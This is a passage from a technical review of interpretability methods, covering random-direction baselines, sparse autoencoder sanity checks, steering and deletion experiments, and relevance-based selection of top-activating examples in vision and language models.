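A coherent list supports a claim about a particular direction only if random directions in the same space, tested with the same corpus, produce coherent lists less often. For example, if people found a clear theme for 90 per cent of a method's vectors and 30 per cent of random directions, the method's vectors would be three times as likely to have a clear theme. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly calls such patterns weak evidence for any particular way of representing concepts.

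If the top examples of a random direction are all about mathematics, then sentences about mathematics do score highest on that direction in that corpus. But the direction also has a small component along many other concepts, so concluding that it represents mathematics would be a mistake.

The BERT result may not apply to every kind of concept vector. A vector trained to separate harsh reviews from kind ones, for example, might easily beat random directions. The same two checks would still be worthwhile and need only a second corpus and a few dozen random vectors. Someone can also alter a model so that its top examples change while its accuracy barely does.

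### Random directions in image networks

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already compared units with random directions in image networks by inspecting the pictures that scored highest on each. With handwritten digits, for example, the top pictures for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for units shared similar kinds of stroke. The researchers concluded that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations".

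Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this conclusion with a different measure and got the opposite result. They used a large collection of pictures with labels for colours, textures, objects and other concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions labelled as each concept:

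IoU = area that is both active and labelled / area that is active, labelled or both

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, was above 0.04. That is a low threshold, because two regions of equal size need to share only about 8 per cent of their area to pass.

They applied the test to 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. They then rotated the axes of the activation space at random, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Later layers could reverse the rotation, so it loses no information, and the network's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on having interpretable units.

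The size of the drop depends partly on the labels, because a rotated unit that responds consistently to something without a label isn't counted. But the original units scored much higher with the same labels.

The two findings are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top pictures, where random directions do well, while Bau and colleagues scored the whole collection, where random directions do badly. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of the study, gives an example of a random mixture of units whose top patches consistently showed heads, but which matched the labelled heads over the whole collection less well than the best original unit did. This is a problem for nearest-neighbour examples, because they come from the top pictures, where it is hardest to tell a learned direction from a random one.

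BERT's neurons might do no better than random directions even on the whole-collection test. AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit separately, which gives the original axes a special role. The final-layer activations in the BERT study don't go through such a step, so there is less reason to expect BERT's concepts to line up with single neurons.

### SAEs trained on random networks

SAEs should have an advantage over neurons, since they are trained to find directions that describe the activations efficiently. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether clear SAE latents show that a language model has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

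For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents from their examples. It then judged whether the words marked in a set of texts matched each description. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random starting vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why the random networks did so well. Even with random weights, a network gives similar activations to different occurrences of the same word, and an SAE can find a direction for that word. If the latent's examples all contain the word "bank", they describe the direction correctly even though the network hasn't learned anything about banks.

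Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one word and rises as it spreads over more words. It increased in later layers of the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models and didn't increase in this way. Ten passages about debt that use different words are therefore better evidence of learning than ten passages that repeat the word "debt", even if both lists are equally easy to describe.

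The results also varied with the type of network. The smallest Pythia models had a clearer gap between trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained networks did better than random ones, among both single-layer language models and models of chess games. They claim only that the average description score may not reveal anything extra that SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

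### SAEs with random directions

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the SAE, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did with Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored 200 latents from each SAE with a description test like the one in SAEBench, using 50 activating texts and 50 random ones, so guessing would score 0.5.

A fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.88. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran a similar test on another Gemma SAE and estimated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.02 gap may therefore be real, but it is very small. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

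The conclusion is fair, but this baseline is much less random than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. That is large for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the decoder could learn a great deal. The encoder, which determines the top examples, was also free to learn.

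A closer equivalent of the BERT comparison is the version with a fixed random encoder, where training could change only the decoder and the activation thresholds. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. So a trained SAE's latents, unlike BERT's neurons, seem to beat random directions by a wide margin. But if nearly a third of random encoder directions produce fairly good descriptions, one clear latent is not strong evidence that the SAE found something special.

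Another check is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between seeds. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text unlike the model's own training data are sensitive to the seed and generalise poorly to other datasets. A latent that appears with only one seed may still have accurate examples, but it would be rash to treat it as one of the model's basic concepts.

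### What the knockoff test measures

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical baseline that sounds as if it would settle the matter. It starts with the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, measured on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each latent, it generates a knockoff, an artificial variable that is correlated with the other latents in the same way but has no connection of its own to whether a review is positive. A classifier then predicts the sentiment from the latents and their knockoffs together. The statistic for latent j is

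Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar selected 129 latents, aiming for at most 10 per cent false discoveries.

These 129 latents help to predict sentiment, but a latent could be "real" without doing so. One that responded perfectly to the names of actors could fail the test because actors appear equally often in good and bad reviews. Enkhbayar's description of the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations is therefore too strong. The test also doesn't use the top examples, so a latent's list could be clear or confusing whether or not the latent was selected.

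### Do broad corpora and sparse latents solve the problem?

One reply to the BERT study is that its corpora were too narrow. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that promote a particular next word, and searched 10,000 prompts from the Pile for each neuron's top examples. They argue that they may have avoided the illusion, partly because these neurons have a specific function and partly because the Pile is varied. In each of 50 cases, the top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and from about four on average.

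This is encouraging, but a count of datasets doesn't show how evenly the prompts were spread. If 17 of 20 prompts came from one dataset and the other three each came from a different one, the count would also be four. Random directions might have equally varied top prompts. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

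The BERT study suggests that this could happen often. For each neuron and each pair of corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped. They did in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, every sentence in one list scored higher than every sentence in the other, so a search of the combined corpora would return ten sentences from only one. The list would look consistent because the other theme would be missing. Searching a broad corpus finds the strongest response overall, but it is safer to search each part separately and compare the lists.

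A more convincing advantage of sparse latents is that they can be zero on a whole corpus, in which case the search returns no examples rather than misleading ones. For example, an SAE latent for questions about song lyrics should be zero on nearly all of Wikipedia. A BERT neuron has ten top sentences in every corpus, even if nothing in that corpus is relevant to it.

Sparse latents can still be misleading when the corpus is narrow. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that responds most strongly to the English phrase "living room" and not at all to French. In a corpus of French and English adverts for flats, it could be mistaken for a detector of English. New text can also show that a list of examples is misleading. In the sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues, eight latents with description scores above 0.9 didn't respond to any of the new texts. For three of them,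 this may just be because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the latent.

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. varied the network and the SAE, but not the corpus. To test the effect of the corpus directly, one could repeat the BERT study with SAE latents. Annotators would see each latent's top examples from several corpora, mixed with lists from an SAE with a random encoder, without knowing which was which. If a latent represents one concept, all its non-empty lists should share a theme.

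## Whether the model uses what the examples show

Even if a direction's examples share a theme in every corpus, they don't show what the network does with the direction. The nearest neighbours at a layer don't depend on later layers, so replacing those layers with ones that ignore the direction would leave every list of examples unchanged.

Examples can also mislead about what causes the activation. If every rabbit in the corpus sits on grass, the examples for a rabbit direction will all show grass, even if the grass adds nothing to their scores. Researchers can test what causes an activation by changing parts of the input, and can then change the activation itself to see how it affects the output.

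### Covering parts of a picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can tell which part of a picture matters to a unit. They took pictures that strongly activate a unit in Inception V1 and made two copies of each, with a plain square over a different part. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

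Each group of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

After allowing for guesses, people knew the answer about 34 per cent of the time with reference images and 20 per cent without them. In the recognition task of Borowski and colleagues, where people only had to pick out the strong activator, the corresponding figure with natural images was 84 per cent. The online setting probably does not explain the gap, because the researchers repeated part of the recognition study online and again found natural images more helpful than synthetic ones.

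A more likely reason is that people can recognise a strong activator from its general appearance. That doesn't help with two copies of the same picture, where they need to know which part matters. A series of photographs of dogs' faces won't show whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face.

The partly blurred references, which left only the most important part of each picture sharp, didn't help, so misleading backgrounds can't be the whole problem. The task is also hard because a square of fixed size may cover only some of what activates the unit, and people tended to do worse when the two copies had similar activations. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

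The 67 per cent may therefore understate what people learn from examples. But always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63 per cent without any reference images, so the examples added little to a simple rule.

### Appending neighbours to film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the neighbours of their four film-review concepts affect the classifier's output. For each concept, they drew five runs of ten words at random from the 500 nearest and added them to the end of every test review. Before the change, the average prediction was 0.516, where lower values are more negative.

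| Concept | Apparent meaning | Average prediction afterwards | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct criticism | 0.103 | 0.280 |
| 2 | Milder negative comments | 0.364 | 0.306 |
| 3 | Plot, in a mostly positive group | 0.594 | 0.174 |
| 4 | Strong praise | 0.678 | 0.141 |

ConceptSHAP, explained below, measures importance. Every change was in the direction expected from the examples, and the first was very large. If most predictions are close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.103 means about four fifths of the positive predictions became negative.

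The paper reports no control using equally negative or positive text that is not close to the concept vector. Words like "worst" and "awful" would lower the prediction of any competent sentiment classifier. The result therefore shows that the neighbours of concept 1 contain text the classifier scores as negative, which the word counts already made likely. It doesn't show that closeness to the vector has any effect beyond that of the text's sentiment.

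A suitable control would use runs of words that get equally negative predictions on their own but have a low cosine with concept 1. If these runs also lowered the average to 0.103, the experiment would be evidence about negative text in general, not about this vector.

Another useful control would be 50 words of ordinary review text. This matters most for concept 3, which was the hardest to interpret and whose neighbours raised the average by only 0.078, a change that arbitrary text might match.

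Even with both controls, new words would change the activations along many directions at once. To test the vector itself, one could keep the review unchanged, remove the part of each activation along concept 1, and measure how the prediction changes.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues also measure how much of the classifier's accuracy they can recover from the concepts alone, which they call completeness. They compute the cosine between each patch and each concept vector and set values below a threshold to zero. A small network then learns to turn these scores back into activations, which go through the remaining layers of the original classifier. The completeness of a set of concepts is

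η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

The film-review classifier has an accuracy of 90 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The four concepts have a completeness of 0.97, so they recover an accuracy of about 89 per cent.

Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and adding up the completeness of each concept doesn't generally give the completeness of the set. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present. Someone who knows whether each concept is present, except for one, can only guess the output, so the completeness of the known concepts is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1, although that concept would be useless by itself.

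ConceptSHAP divides the credit among the concepts using the Shapley value from game theory. A concept's value is the average rise in completeness when it joins the set, taken over every order in which the concepts could join. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept B alone has 0.7, and the two together have 0.9. A adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its value is 0.4. B adds 0.7 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its value is 0.5.

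Concepts 1 and 2 of the film reviews show that a concept with more strongly worded neighbours isn't always more important. Appending the neighbours of concept 1 lowered the average prediction by 0.413, nearly three times as much as appending those of concept 2, but concept 2 has a slightly higher ConceptSHAP. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 detects weakly negative text that concept 1 misses. This is plausible, because a phrase like "worst film ever" is enough to identify a negative review, but many negative reviews use milder wording.

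Concept 2 may not be more important than concept 1. ConceptSHAP values should add up to the completeness of the whole set, but the four published values add up to 0.901 instead of 0.97. The missing 0.069 is more than twice the difference between the values for concepts 1 and 2. It is safer to conclude that the two concepts are about equally important, which is still surprising given how differently their neighbours affect the prediction.

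A vector can also have high importance without the classifier relying on what people see in its nearest examples. The threshold was a cosine of 0.3 for the film reviews and 0 for the animal pictures, so every patch of an animal picture with a positive cosine contributes to the score. The grass vector's importance for rabbits could come partly from patches that look nothing like grass and would never appear among its nearest examples.

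### Steering with single latents

Steering changes an activation directly and leaves the input unchanged. Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to process them. They attached an SAE to CLIP, fixed the value of one latent at every position in the picture, and let LLaVA answer as usual.

In one example, LLaVA received a plain white picture and a request for a love poem. As a latent for pencils was increased, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. With negative values of a latent for knives, LLaVA at first described the knives on a chopping board as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries next to them.

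To test more latents, Pach and colleagues asked for a one-word description of the white picture and used CLIP to compare the answer with the 16 images that most activate the latent. Over 1,000 latents, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, the names of object classes had a similarity of 0.283 with a correct picture and 0.185 with a random one. Steering therefore covered about half the distance between these two values. (The paper's figure of 22 per cent is the increase relative to the unsteered score.)

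This is fairly good evidence that top images often predict a latent's effect, because it compares the effect with the same images a person would use to name the latent. However, LLaVA's unsteered answers about a white picture, which have nothing to do with any particular latent, still scored well above the 0.185 for mismatched names, so some words must be fairly similar to almost any picture. Comparing each steered answer with the top images of a different latent would show how much of the increase is specific to the steered latent.

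The researchers also held each latent at a value of 100 across the whole picture. This shows how LLaVA can use a direction that strong, which may differ from how it normally uses the direction.

Activation and effect also agree in a self-driving model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits road scenes by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and identifies the latents that respond most. Directly increasing the latents that became more active after an edit tended to make the model brake harder.

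This agreement doesn't always hold. In the language models that Arad and colleagues tested, latents that scored well only on their activations were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

### Deleting latents

Steering can show that a latent can change the output, but not that the model depends on it. Deletion tests this by setting the latent to zero. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared deletion with blurring the part of the picture that the examples show, using a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The top patches for the eight latents he chose mostly showed parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

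| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the top patch and its surroundings | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur a random region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Delete the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the region lowered the score 46 times as much as deleting the latent. The examples pointed to a part of the picture that the classifier depends on, but the latent supplied very little of the information from that part. Blurring the landing gear removes all the information the network could get from it, while deleting one latent leaves the other 8,191 in place, and several of those may carry information about landing gear.

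Deletion can therefore understate a concept's importance. If three latents represent landing gear, deleting any one may barely affect the prediction, even though deleting all three could change it. Sharma suggests deleting groups of related latents in future work.

The blurring results probably exaggerate how much more the chosen regions matter than random ones. A random region may contain mostly sky, and it is smaller if it lies at the edge of the picture. Blurring a different part of the same aircraft would be a fairer comparison.

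Filus and Pokuciński tested whether coherence scores predict the effect of deleting latents. They used 18 SAEs on each of three image models, and for each SAE they trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 classes of image from the latents. They then deleted up to 32 latents at once, choosing those with the largest weights for one class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell.

SAEs with higher average coherence lost more accuracy when latents were deleted. With one latent deleted, the correlation between coherence and accuracy loss ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 across the three models and both coherence scores. With 32 deleted, the correlations for CLIP fell to 0.16 for the Tversky score and 0.00 for the MonoSemanticity score, while the other models' correlations were still between 0.58 and 0.92.

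These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that a coherent latent matters more than an incoherent one in the same SAE. Sparsity could explain much of the pattern. If only ten latents are active on each picture, each one carries more of the information than if 64 are active, so deleting it lowers accuracy more. SAEs limited to ten active latents also tend to have higher Tversky scores, partly because of how the score works. The experiment also measures the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the latents, so it can't show whether CLIP itself uses them.

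### Why activations can't settle the question

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that activations and outputs on ordinary inputs don't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and y is 0 on every input in the corpus. One network outputs x and another outputs x + 5y. They give the same outputs on the corpus, so any statistic from the corpus is the same for both. But adding 1 to y doesn't change the first network's output and raises the second's by 5.

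Real interventions can have this problem too. In the sets of prompts that Guo and colleagues tested, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the activations varied. (Each set had at most 11 prompts, so a larger corpus would cover more directions.)

Researchers who have access to the network can get the missing information from its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each number of the activation. For a small intervention,

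change in output ≈ change in activation · gradient

Guo and colleagues used the gradient to predict the effect of deleting single latents in four combinations of language model and SAE. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A linear fit between activations and outputs was correct in only 17 to 35 per cent. Those figures are below 50 per cent probably because the fit used only the final token, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only on earlier tokens.

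In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 per cent as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this kind of task hardly changed the probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent. They chose this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked latent has the larger effect.

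They compare ways of choosing latents, but the argument applies to examples as well. A list of top-activating examples contains even less information than the statistics they studied, because it doesn't use the model's outputs.

### Choosing examples by relevance

One solution is to rank examples by how much the direction contributes to the output. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) do this for the filters of image classifiers in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method starts with the score of one class and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

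The examples for a filter are then the pictures in which it receives the most relevance. A picture where the filter has an activation of 10 that doesn't affect the class score gets a relevance of 0, so it ranks below a picture where an activation of 2 does affect the score.

The two rankings can lead to different interpretations. In the classifier VGG-16, several filters respond to a watermark on a picture of a safe. Their top-activating examples suggest that they detect white strokes, but their most relevant examples show that the classifier uses them for white strokes in written characters. One of these filters is also relevant to whistles, mops and can openers, because many training pictures of these objects have similar watermarks. It also has legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

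Achtibat and colleagues also examined four filters that respond to buttons. All four are active on both laptops and remote controls, so their activations don't show that the model uses them differently. Two respond to round buttons and count as evidence for a remote control and against a laptop, while a third, which responds to keyboard keys, does the opposite. The fourth receives little or no relevance for either class and matters mainly for typewriter keyboards.

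A user study tested whether these explanations help people judge if a black border around a picture had affected a classifier's prediction. With relevance-based examples and heatmaps, participants were right 89 per cent of the time when the border mattered and 73 per cent when it didn't. With Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. The study compared these explanations only with heatmaps, so it doesn't show that examples chosen by relevance are better than those chosen by activation.

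Relevance is also only an estimate of a filter's influence, and it depends on the rule for dividing the score. When the researchers deleted the 20 most relevant watermark filters in the picture of the safe, they found that the filters had helped the classifier but were not decisive. Deletion is therefore a useful check on the examples this method selects.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) add the results of an intervention to the usual examples. They raise or lower a latent in an image model and use a decoder to turn the changed activations back into a picture. For one latent, the top examples showed birds with pale tails, so the latent could have represented the tail's colour, its pose or simply a bird in flight. Increasing the latent turned the tail feathers white, which suggests that it represents colour.

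They tested the explanations with GPT-5.6-Terra as the judge. It saw two new pictures that were similar overall but had very different activations, and had to choose the one that activated the latent more. These are the averages over four collections of pictures and two image models:

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Text description | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.8% |
| Top examples and interventions | 67.5% |
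| Top and low-activation examples | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of picture | 72.7% |

Interventions added about one percentage point, while low-activation examples added five. For anyone who wants to predict activations, a few low-activation pictures therefore give much more benefit for the effort than a decoder.

The interventions may have helped so little because they were unreliable. Gu and colleagues found that changing a latent in this way moved its activation in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time. The task also favours ordinary examples, because it tests understanding of activations rather than effects. A fairer test of interventions and relevance-based examples would be to ask people how deleting the latent will change a model's prediction. None of these studies uses that task to compare examples chosen by activation with examples chosen by relevance.
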